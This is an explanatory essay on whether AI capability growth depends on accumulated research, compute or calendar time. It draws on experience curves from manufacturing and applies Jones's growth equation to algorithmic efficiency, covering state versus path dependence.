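# Cumulative learning and path dependence in models of AI capability growth

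## What does it mean to say that AI progress is cumulative?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence use a rule to estimate what future systems will be able to do from things people can count, such as years, computing power and researchers. Many of these rules include a cumulative learning effect, which means that new progress depends on the stock of past work. Past discoveries may make new ones easier to find, or new ones may be harder to find because researchers have already made the easy ones. Economists have long studied this question in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the economists' equations to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Two forecasters who agree about every past data point can still disagree about the future if only one of them includes the effect.

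### Compute, algorithms and capability

A modern language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer processes a large amount of text and repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers so that the network predicts the text better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Capability is how well the trained system performs across tasks, according to a stated measure. If the training method stays the same, more training compute generally produces a more capable system.

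Algorithmic progress lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. It is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counts better training data as well as better network designs and training methods. It suspects that data may account for most of the gain.

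Suppose an old recipe needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs only a quarter of that. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, which is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match the old recipe. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the old recipe's efficiency is set at 1, the new method's is 4. A developer who uses the full 10^24 FLOP on the new method therefore has 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, and gets a model as good as the old recipe would have produced with four times the training compute. If the developer also triples the training compute, effective compute rises to twelve times the old recipe's original 10^24 FLOP.

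Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated that the compute required for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, or fell 2.8 times a year. The similar rates lend both estimates some support, but matching a weak model from 2019 is a narrow test. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would also cover what models can do after the first stage of training.

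Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the relationship into one line:

C = k · log(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The constant k determines how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor. An improvement that raises b by Δb increases capability as much as multiplying compute by exp(Δb/k), which is the compute-equivalent gain.

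The formula assumes that a new method gives the same gain to a small training run as to a huge one. This isn't true of scale-dependent algorithms, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute, so any figure for their gain has to specify the scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contains the standard example, a comparison of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. Epoch AI reads the results as showing that the Transformer's gain was 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

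### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who took different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A move from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a steep benchmark, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a shallow one. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or compute figures, so a straight-line relationship between ECI and either of those is an empirical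 finding rather than an assumption built into the index. A single score can hide differences between skills. In the earlier version of the index, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR pays professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.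 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds far longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

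### Four claims under one word

The claim that AI progress is cumulative may mean that past work helps later work, because researchers inherit code, published results, trained models and a sense of what fails. It may also mean nearly the opposite, that past work uses up the easy ideas and leaves harder ones. Both can be true at once, and a record of total progress shows only their net effect.

Economists express that balance as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in an input. In the growth equation that Cunningham and colleagues borrow, one elasticity links the level of algorithmic efficiency to the rate of new improvements, and it combines the help and the hindrance. A related measure, the returns to research, often written r, is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency for each one per cent rise in cumulative research effort. Research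 effort here means the combined flow of researchers, experimental compute and AI labour into improving algorithms. If r is 1, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency.

A different claim is that capability rises with the logarithm of some accumulated input. Under Wright's law, a closely related rule in manufacturing, unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The graph of that rule is called an experience curve. A logarithmic curve does not prove learning, because a developer could produce one by repeating a fixed recipe with ever more compute, without any researcher learning anything.

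Finally, the claim may be that the order and timing of steps have lasting effects. This is logically separate from the other claims, because past research could help enormously and still help by the same amount whatever order it came in.

### What a logarithm does

A logarithm turns multiplication into addition. In base 10, the logarithm of 10 is 1, of 100 is 2 and of 1,000 is 3, so multiplying the input by 10 adds 1 to the output. Doubling the input adds about 0.3, whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from a million to two million.

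Suppose that capability rises with the base-10 logarithm of accumulated research and that a field does the same amount of research every year. In the second year, accumulated research doubles and capability gains 0.3. In the eleventh year, accumulated research grows by a tenth and capability gains only 0.04. To keep gaining 0.3 a year, the field must double its accumulated research every year. Steady growth in capability is therefore compatible with steeply diminishing returns, as long as the amount of research done each year keeps growing exponentially.

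The claim also depends on the measure of capability. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points on its capabilities index (ECI) corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. Suppose a tenfold increase in some input adds 10 ECI points. Progress on the index is then logarithmic in that input. At the launch rate, the time horizon grows fourfold for every tenfold increase in the input, which is a power law and looks far more dramatic. Neither description is the true one. The index already has a logarithm built in, because on any given benchmark each extra point multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor.

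To compare the two measures, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes its growth roughly linear. But equal steps on the logarithmic scale need not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some apparent bursts of progress may therefore come from how progress is measured.

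### State dependence and path dependence

Two hypothetical labs start with an algorithmic efficiency of 1 and have the same staff and compute for two years. Each spends one year cleaning its training data and one year designing a new network, but Lab A cleans first and Lab B designs first. If cleaning always doubles efficiency and the new design always triples it, both labs finish at 6. If a forecaster can then predict their third year from that level alone, their progress shows state dependence, meaning that its rate depends on the level already reached, however the lab reached it.

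In a variation on this example, Lab B has to test its candidate designs on dirty data, so it picks one that copes well with dirt but only doubles efficiency once the data are clean. Lab B finishes at 4, despite spending the same amount as Lab A on the same two projects. This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order or timing of past steps even when the total inputs are equal. How much it matters depends on how easily Lab B can switch designs. The gap matters little if switching takes a week, but it could last for years if Lab B's chips, code and staff have all become suited to the inferior design.

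Timing can also matter in a milder way. A hundred researchers working for one year may duplicate each other's experiments more than ten researchers working for ten years, and so make less progress with the same total effort. But if those years affect later progress only through the capability level they produced, a forecaster who knows that level doesn't need the history. Path dependence in the outcome is therefore compatible with state dependence in the next step.

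The boundary between path dependence and ordinary state dependence also depends on what the forecaster records. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes whose compute requirements add, so that overall efficiency A obeys 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. Suppose one lab has component efficiencies of 4 and 4, and another has 2.5 and 10. Both have an overall efficiency of 2. If each lab doubles its second component, the first lab rises to 2.67 and the second to only 2.22. To a forecaster who recorded only overall efficiency, this difference would seem to depend on the labs' histories, but the component efficiencies just before the doubling fully explain it. The practical dispute is over how much information about the past a forecaster needs to keep, and anyone who uses a single running total is assuming that very little is needed.

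### Three rival drivers

The simplest candidate is calendar time. A time trend models progress as depending only on the date, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The date stands in for whatever usually happens in a year, so the trend holds only as long as those things continue. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which are trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared, against 6 points a year for models without that training. A single linear trend would have missed this change.

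Compute is the second candidate. It can raise capability directly, and it can also raise measured algorithmic efficiency if the important methods work better at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of what earlier researchers credited to a flow of new ideas may have come from growing compute budgets. The paper cites an estimate that the budgets of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Because that growth was so regular, a capability that rose linearly with the logarithm of compute would also have risen nearly linearly over time, and we could not tell the two explanations apart from the historical chart alone.

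The remaining candidate is accumulated research, the only one of the three that amounts to a cumulative learning effect in the full sense. Its predictions differ from the others' when the inputs stop growing together. If compute stayed fixed for two years while research continued, a time trend would predict progress at the usual rate, a pure compute model would predict no progress, and a research model would predict progress at a pace that depended on how fast the stock of research was still growing. If a lab doubled its research effort on unchanged hardware, only the research model would predict faster progress.

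Something like that second case may be under way. METR spent from August to October 2026 reviewing internal data at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but this estimate was very uncertain. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A larger flow of research effort would also speed up progress even if the stock of past research didn't matter.

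## What do learning curves in other technologies show?

Wright's law, under which each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by the same percentage, is named after the engineer Theodore Wright, who found the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. Its formula is

c = c₁ · Z^(−b)

Here Z is the number of units made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first one, and b sets the pace of improvement. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a 20% fall per doubling means 2^(−b) = 0.8, or b ≈ 0.32. If the 100th aircraft costs $1 million, the 200th costs $800,000, the 400th costs $640,000 and the 800th costs $512,000. At a constant rate of production, each further 20% fall takes longer than the last.

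The exponent b is an elasticity, so a value of 0.32 means that 1% more cumulative production lowers the cost by about 0.32%. The exponent varies widely between technologies. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated it for 51 products. Their figures imply that each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by about 5% for wind turbines, 23% for solar modules and 45% for transistors. They suspect that the choice of products in early studies had a lot to do with the famous 20% figure.

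### Why would costs fall with experience?

The obvious explanation is learning by doing, in which workers and managers get better at the job with practice. Psychologists see similar curves when people practise simple tasks, such as reading inverted text, and there the practice is clearly the cause. The cause is harder to identify in factories. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe the best-known example, the Liberty cargo ships that American yards built during the Second World War. In 1965 Rapping credited the falling hours per ship to experience, but in 2001 Thompson collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that most of the gain came from more capital.

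Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen offered another explanation in a 2000 study of a large chemicals producer. They argued that past sales lead a firm to expect future sales, which make research into cheaper production worth paying for. Costs would then fall as output rises, even if nobody learned anything from making the product. In their data, cost followed experience most closely for the products that had their own research projects.

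*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives the learning curve from trial and error. For a technology with a single component whose cost c lies between 0 and 1, an engineer repeatedly draws a new cost at random from that range and keeps it only if it is lower. The chance of an improvement is c, so improvements become rarer as the cost falls. Each improvement halves the cost on average, so the expected change per attempt is −c²/2. The cost therefore follows a power law, falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

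Real components depend on each other. In the full model, changing one component forces the engineer to redraw the costs of d components together, and the change survives only if their combined cost falls. Several draws now have to come out well at once, which is much less likely. The exponent becomes

b = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γd is 1, cost halves with every doubling of attempts. If γd is 3, it falls by about 20%, close to Wright's aircraft. The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run exponent. If some components have more links than others, the slowest-improving one eventually accounts for most of the cost, and progress may consist of long flat stretches broken by large drops whose timing depends on luck.

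The engineer in this model guesses at random every time and learns nothing from earlier attempts. The past matters only through the current design, which gets harder to beat as it improves. This is state dependence, as described in the previous section, and past improvements only make further ones harder. The model still produces an experience curve. Its horizontal axis counts attempts rather than units produced, and McNerney and colleagues list production, investment, research spending and even time as possible proxies for attempts.

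### When Wright's law and a time trend are the same

In 1979 Sahal pointed out that the evidence for Wright's law is often equally good evidence for a plain time trend. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g and cost falls exponentially at rate m:

Z = Z₀ · e^(gt) and c = c₀ · e^(−mt)

The first equation gives t = ln(Z/Z₀)/g. Putting that into the second gives

c = c₀ · (Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

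This is Wright's law with exponent m/g. Any data that fit one description fit the other equally well, regardless of which, if either, is the cause. The relationship holds closely for solar modules. In data from Lafond and colleagues, module prices fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318, which predicts an exponent of 0.381. The directly estimated exponent was 0.380.

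The ups and downs of real production mostly don't separate the two laws, because adding up past output smooths them. If annual production grows at 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an approximation by Lafond and colleagues puts the standard deviation of cumulative production's growth rate at only about 2 points.

Wright's law and the time trend make different predictions when production stops growing. Suppose solar factories had held output at the next year's level for ten years instead of expanding. Cumulative production would have risen to about 4.7 times its starting level, and Wright's law would have predicted a price fall of about 45%. The time trend would have predicted a 70% fall, the same as if the factories had expanded.

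### Which law forecasts better?

Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws by making forecasts from successive points in each technology's past. At each point, they estimated both laws from six years of data, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and checked the forecasts against what had happened. Their 51 series covered chemicals, energy, hardware, consumer durables and food.

When the time trend predicted too high a cost, Wright's law usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better overall, but the test favored it because the researchers gave it the actual future path of cumulative production, which no real forecaster would have. They had also drawn their data largely from published experience curves and kept only products whose output was growing. Sahal's result would lead us to expect a near-tie under those conditions, and the near-tie provides very little evidence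 about whether production causes costs to fall.

Both laws also become unreliable quickly when the history is short. In the simplest version of the time-trend model, the variance of the forecast error is

K² · (τ + τ²/n)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and n is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having the trend itself slightly wrong. With five yearly changes and a 20-year forecast, the second term is four times the first. At the volatility of solar prices, a typical error would be a factor of about 4.6 in either direction. The history of modern language models is also short, so this part of the lesson probably carries over.

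Some researchers think the time trend is the more basic of the two laws. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, point to earlier work on 30 technologies in which performance improved exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. They conclude that the trend does not depend on measures of effort. These cases are useful because they help separate the effect of time from that of effort. But patents are a rough measure of effort, and a technology's own patent count misses work in other fields that can also improve it.

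Sometimes neither law holds, and costs rise even as time passes and experience accumulates. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls explain at least part of the reversal. The plants' average efficiency had risen more than tenfold in 80 years, but it stalled at about a third in the 1960s. After that, the fuel cost of electricity depended largely on the price of coal, which has no long-run trend. Even if construction became cheaper again, the price of coal would eventually set a floor on the cost of electricity that more experience with power plants would not lower.

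### A wartime natural experiment

To find out whether experience really lowers costs, researchers need production to change for reasons unrelated to cost. Otherwise a falling price may raise sales, so that cost drives experience and not the other way round. Nordhaus showed in 2014 how badly this can mislead. Let outside progress lower costs at rate a, let b be the true learning exponent, let demand grow at rate d for outside reasons, and let each 1% price cut raise sales by ε%. With steady growth, a regression of cost on experience alone finds an exponent of

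(a + bd)/(d + aε)

If experience has no effect (b = 0), a and d are both 5% a year, and ε is 1, the regression still gives an exponent of 0.5, an apparent 29% fall in cost with each doubling.

The Second World War offers a way around this. The American military bought the weapons it needed largely regardless of price, and output surged and then dropped, so experience no longer rose smoothly with time. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had fallen steeply by the following spring, but the labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. This suggests that the decline in hours came from accumulated experience rather than the current scale of production, although a time trend would also predict it.

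In the wartime study, Lafond and colleagues used three datasets to estimate how much of the fall in each product's cost was associated with experience making that product and how much with a time trend common to all products in the same dataset.

| Wartime data | Cost fall per doubling of experience, allowing for the time trend | Time trend's share of the average cost fall |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
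| Early and late unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract price indices for branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), sums this up as "roughly similar proportions". This is the best evidence here that increasing production can itself lower costs, and that a simple experience curve exaggerates the effect. When the researchers ran the standard regression on the labour data without the time trend, they reproduced Wright's 20%.

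I would not lean hard on the exact split.

The contract-price result disappears if each branch has its own time trend, though the margins of error are then very wide. The time trend's share also depends on how much experience firms are assumed to have had before the war, and could plausibly rise to about 70%. Mishina's study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, which is not what cumulative learning predicts. Lafond and colleagues did not find that pattern across their wider data. They also lacked monthly research figures for each product, so "experience" here covers anything that grew along with cumulative output, including research.

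### An informal check on semiconductors

In an online discussion of the AI Futures model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding and research, one participant argued that a straight line over time would forecast AI better than a model built on inputs. Participants tested this idea with a similar comparison on Moore's law for computer chips. The chip trend fitted poorly against the logarithm of the industry's yearly revenue and investment, notably better against cumulative investment, and slightly better still against calendar years.

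This informal check covered one technology, relied at least partly on a plot generated by Claude, and stopped at 2010, roughly when the original form of Moore's law ended. The commenter guessed that cumulative investment would do better after that date, because investment slowed as the trend ended. A small difference in fit before 2010 is weak evidence anyway if cumulative investment was growing at a fairly steady rate, for the reason Sahal gave. The suggestion that time is a good predictor only until the trend in investment changes is more useful to a forecaster than the ranking.

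### What is the unit in AI?

Cumulative production is easy to count for an aircraft factory but much harder to define for an AI developer. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, compares an engineer planning a large training run to someone using Wright's curve with tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) in place of aircraft. He also warns that people use the term "learning curve" in machine learning for three different relationships: error against the number of training examples, error against the number of passes of the training algorithm, and error against resources such as compute. A claim about the curve's shape can't be interpreted without knowing which quantity is on the horizontal axis. All three relationships describe how a model learns, not how a research field learns to build better models.

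The shape of a curve doesn't show its cause either. In Novikov's basic model, a learner masters each situation the first time it appears, and the error is the chance that the next situation is new. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If a few are common and many are rare, with the frequency of the k-th most common proportional to k^(−(1+β)), the error falls as a power law with exponent β/(1+β). Setting β to 0.5 gives an exponent of one third, so the error falls by about 20% with each doubling of examples. This matches the curves for Wright's aircraft and for the random search with γd equal to 3, though the mechanism is unrelated to either. The model is very simple and leaves out any ability to generalise from one situation to another, but it shows that a forecaster can't infer from a smooth power law that researchers are learning.

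Sahal's equivalence is algebraic, so it applies to AI as much as to solar panels, and steadily growing compute budgets create the same problem for AI. The wartime percentages don't transfer in the same way, because they come largely from the mass production of fixed designs. AI developers keep replacing their designs, and a finished model costs little to copy. In the semiconductor discussion, another participant suggested that the closest AI counterpart to a factory's experience curve would be the cost of serving a token plotted against the number of tokens served. That comparison is sensible, but it measures the cost of running AI rather than its capability.

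For AI capability, the nearest equivalent of unit cost is the training compute needed to reach a fixed score, and that of experience is cumulative research effort. Wright's exponent b is then the same quantity as r, the returns to research. A forecaster who used the aircraft exponent of 0.32 would assume that each doubling of research effort cuts the required compute by only 20%. Manufacturing data provide no basis for preferring that figure to the 5% for wind turbines or the 45% for transistors.

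## How do growth models make new progress depend on old?

Wright's law links efficiency to accumulated effort, but it doesn't explain how one year's research changes what the next year's can achieve. Growth economists start with an equation for that effect, in which the speed of new discovery depends on what people have already discovered. They then work out the resulting curve. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, the curve follows Wright's law, and the derivation explains its exponent.

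### Jones's equation

In many growth models of the early 1990s, technology improved at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that evidence from industrialised countries contradicts this. An unrefereed preprint, *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, reports that research effort has risen roughly tenfold since 1950, while long-run growth has stayed broadly stable.

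Jones changed the equation so that past discoveries could make further growth harder to achieve. Cunningham and colleagues apply his version to AI. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, it reads

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the efficiency a field adds per year. Jones's equation can also include a constant factor, which a suitable choice of units for R sets to 1.

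The exponent λ determines how much progress increases when more effort is applied at the same time. Doubling this year's effort doubles this year's improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 1/2. The increase may be smaller because teams duplicate each other's experiments or because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

The exponent 1−β determines how the existing stock affects new progress. Suppose a field's efficiency has doubled since last year and its effort hasn't changed. If β is 0, the field now adds twice as much efficiency per year as before, so its percentage growth is the same. If β is 1, it adds the same amount as before, so its percentage growth halves. If β is 2, it adds half as much as before, and its percentage growth falls to a quarter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the usual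 explanation for a positive β, that researchers make the easiest improvements first.

Whether past work appears to help (β below 1) or hinder (β above 1) depends on how efficiency is measured. Suppose one economist measures efficiency by A and another by a score that rises as the square of A. If the first finds a β of 1.5, the second will find a β of 0.75 from the same history, so the first would conclude that past work hinders and the second that it helps. They would still agree that β is positive, and therefore that percentage growth slows when effort stays constant, because a change of measure of this kind does not alter the sign of β.

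The equation also treats research effort as a single quantity, although it includes people, experimental compute and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues combine these inputs by weighting each one's growth rate by its share of spending. If a lab spends a quarter of its research budget on people, whose number grows at 20% a year, and three-quarters on compute, which grows at 60%, its research effort grows at 50%. This method lets a forecaster use the record of human research to predict what AI researchers will do, but it assumes that all the inputs interact with the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. That assumption would fail if AI systems were much better than people at finding ideas that people had missed.

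### Growth at constant effort

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, g_A:

g_A = R^λ / A^β

If effort is constant, whether growth speeds up or slows down depends only on β. The table shows three fields that each start with an efficiency of 1 and a growth rate of 100% a year, compounded continuously.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
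| β = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| β = 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| β = −0.25 | 1 | 3.2 | 16 | 256 |

With β at 1, efficiency keeps rising, but its growth rate drops from 100% to 25% in three years. With β at 0, growth is exponential. With β at −0.25, each improvement speeds up the next enough to make the growth rate rise, and efficiency becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. The exponential case requires β to be exactly 0, and even the slightest departure eventually leads to one of the other two outcomes.

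No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation with a constant negative β must stop applying at some point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises with the level while outside inputs stay fixed, from an intelligence explosion, in which capability reaches infinity in a finite time. They also expect the exponents to change as a field develops. For example, once the low-level programs that run a network's calculations on its chips achieve 50% of the possible efficiency, researchers can at most double that efficiency, however fast they were improving it before. Efficiency would grow rapidly for a while and then level off.

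One value of β may not fit every kind of algorithm. Forethought cites an analysis of algorithms, most of them unrelated to AI, that covers several decades of work on problems with large datasets. Nearly half of the classes of algorithms hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. That comparison doesn't measure β, since it leaves out how much effort went into each class, but such a wide range would be surprising if all algorithms had similar exponents and received similar attention.

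In the research that Cunningham and colleagues review, β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The solution below assumes that β is also positive for AI, but whether it is remains an empirical question.

### From Jones's equation to Wright's law

To solve the equation, first collect everything that involves A on the left:

A^(β−1) · dA = R^λ · dt

Then add up both sides from the starting date, when efficiency was A₀:

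(A^β − A₀^β) / β = ∫R^λ dt

Rearranging gives

A^β = A₀^β + β∫R^λ dt

The integral ∫R^λ dt is a running total of research, in which each year's effort counts after being raised to the power λ. Taking logarithms produces

log A = (1/β) · log(A₀^β + β∫R^λ dt)

Once the running total is large compared with the starting stock, A₀ hardly matters. Each doubling of the running total then multiplies efficiency by 2^(1/β), so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a constant percentage, which is Wright's law applied to ideas. Each doubling halves the required compute if β is 1 and cuts it by about 21% if β is 3, close to Wright's figure for aircraft.

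The random-search model of McNerney and colleagues is a special case of Jones's model. Its exponent of 1/(γd), for d linked components, matches Jones's solution if β equals γd and attempts replace research effort. On that reading, a high β can reflect a design whose parts are hard to change separately rather than a field that is running out of ideas.

The starting stock acts like research done before the count began. A forecaster who starts counting late will see efficiency respond weakly at first, because doubling the newly counted research adds little to a large total. If β is 1 and the starting stock is worth 100 units of research, going from 10 new units to 20 raises efficiency by only 9%, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by 91%.

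### Steady growth

Research effort in AI hasn't been constant. To see what happens when it grows, take the logarithm of the expression for the growth rate:

ln g_A = λ · ln R − β · ln A

Then differentiate with respect to time, writing g_R for the growth rate of effort:

(dg_A/dt) / g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side is zero and

g_A = (λ/β) · g_R

The proofs appendix of *Automation Thresholds* derives the same result, with φ in place of 1−β. When effort grows steadily and β is positive, growth settles at this rate because the right side of the equation is negative whenever g_A is above that rate, which slows growth down, and positive whenever g_A is below it, which speeds growth up.

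The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If effort grows at 50% a year and r is 0.8, efficiency grows at 40% a year. In principle, r is therefore fairly easy to estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues propose dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

In Jones's revision, a one-off increase in research effort speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose a field doubles its effort overnight and effort then resumes its usual growth. In the older models, efficiency would grow twice as fast from then on. In Jones's model, its growth rate jumps by a factor of 2^λ and gradually returns to its old value, leaving efficiency permanently higher by a factor of 2^(λ/β) than without the doubling. Efficiency can grow faster in the long run only if effort does too. In the economy as a whole, the number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever, so Jones found that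 long-run growth depends on quantities such as the rate of population growth.

Data from steady growth can identify only the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. A field with λ = 1 and β = 2 has the same r, 0.5, as one with λ = 1/2 and β = 1. If research effort doubles every year, efficiency grows by 41% a year in both fields, so data from those years cannot distinguish them. If effort then stays level for ten years, efficiency rises 2.8-fold in the first field and 4.5-fold in the second, compared with 32-fold in both if effort had kept doubling. An accurate estimate of r from the years of steady growth is therefore not enough to predict how much progress slows when effort stops growing.

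For the same reason, the slope of an experience curve can depend on how effort is spread over time. Take the field with λ = 1/2 and β = 1. If its effort is constant, doubling its cumulative research effort eventually doubles its efficiency. If its effort grows exponentially, the same doubling raises efficiency by only 41%, because more of the work happens in years when effort is high and each unit of it adds less. A forecaster can use the same r for all patterns of effort only if λ is 1.

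### One equation for compute and research

The formula from Ho and colleagues, C = k · log(F) + b, makes capability C depend on training compute F and the quality of algorithms b. Since effective compute is A · F, that quality can be written as k · log(A) plus a constant, c₀. Substituting the solution of Jones's equation gives

C = c₀ + k · log F + (k/β) · log(A₀^β + β∫R^λ dt)

Capability now has a compute term and a cumulative research term. The compute term covers only the training run that produced a given model, so if a lab trains its next model with a tenth of the compute, the term falls at once, regardless of how much compute the lab used in the past. The research term includes all past research and can never fall, because the growth model doesn't account for staff who leave, code that nobody maintains or methods that stop working on new hardware.

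Under steady growth, both terms rise in a straight line over time. Suppose a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a capability index, training compute grows fourfold each year, and research raises efficiency 2.5-fold each year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, and the index rises by 10 points a year, about 6 from compute and 4 from research. The index would rise just as fast if the two growth rates were swapped, so it cannot by itself show how much each source contributes.

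More chips can raise both the compute term and the research term, because research effort includes the compute used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI devoted about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. Extra chips can raise the compute term as soon as a lab uses them for a bigger training run, but they raise the research term gradually, as the additional experiments add to the running total of research effort.

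The combined equation also treats every algorithmic advance as a saving of compute, at whatever scale the developer works. Forethought separates efficiency improvements, which let developers do roughly the same thing with less compute, from capability improvements, which let systems do new things or do them better. Its example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting GPT-3.5 for conversation and adding a simple interface. These changes plainly made the system more useful, but it is hard to express that improvement as an amount of compute. Researchers can use a benchmark to estimate a compute-equivalent gain, but the estimate will depend on what the benchmark tests.

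### Where timing enters

Two labs each have 100 units of research effort, and λ is 1/2. The first uses all 100 in one year, which contributes √100, or 10, to the integral. The second uses 10 units a year for ten years. Each year contributes √10, or about 3.16, so the ten years contribute about 31.6. The second lab ends up with more than three times as much effective research from the same total effort.

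The effect on efficiency depends on β. If both labs start at an efficiency of 1 and β is 1, the hurried lab reaches 11 and the patient one 32.6. If β is 1/2, they reach 36 and about 283.

The patient lab needs ten years to get there. With β at 1, its efficiency after one year is 4.2, compared with 11 for the hurried lab. It catches up a little over three years after the start, when it has spent about 32 units. A company that expects a rival to release a better model next year may reasonably choose to hurry and accept the waste.

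Spreading effort out achieves more only because λ is below 1. If λ were exactly 1, each lab would add 100 to the integral, and only total effort would matter. If λ were above 1, as it might be if large teams could attempt projects that small ones couldn't, concentrating effort would achieve more.

The order of the years makes no difference in any of these cases. A lab that spends 90 units in one year and 10 in the next adds 9.5 and then 3.2 to the integral. A lab that does the reverse adds 3.2 and then 9.5, so both finish with the same efficiency. Jones's equation therefore allows for path dependence through the concentration of effort but not through its order. Progress in the model is also state-dependent.

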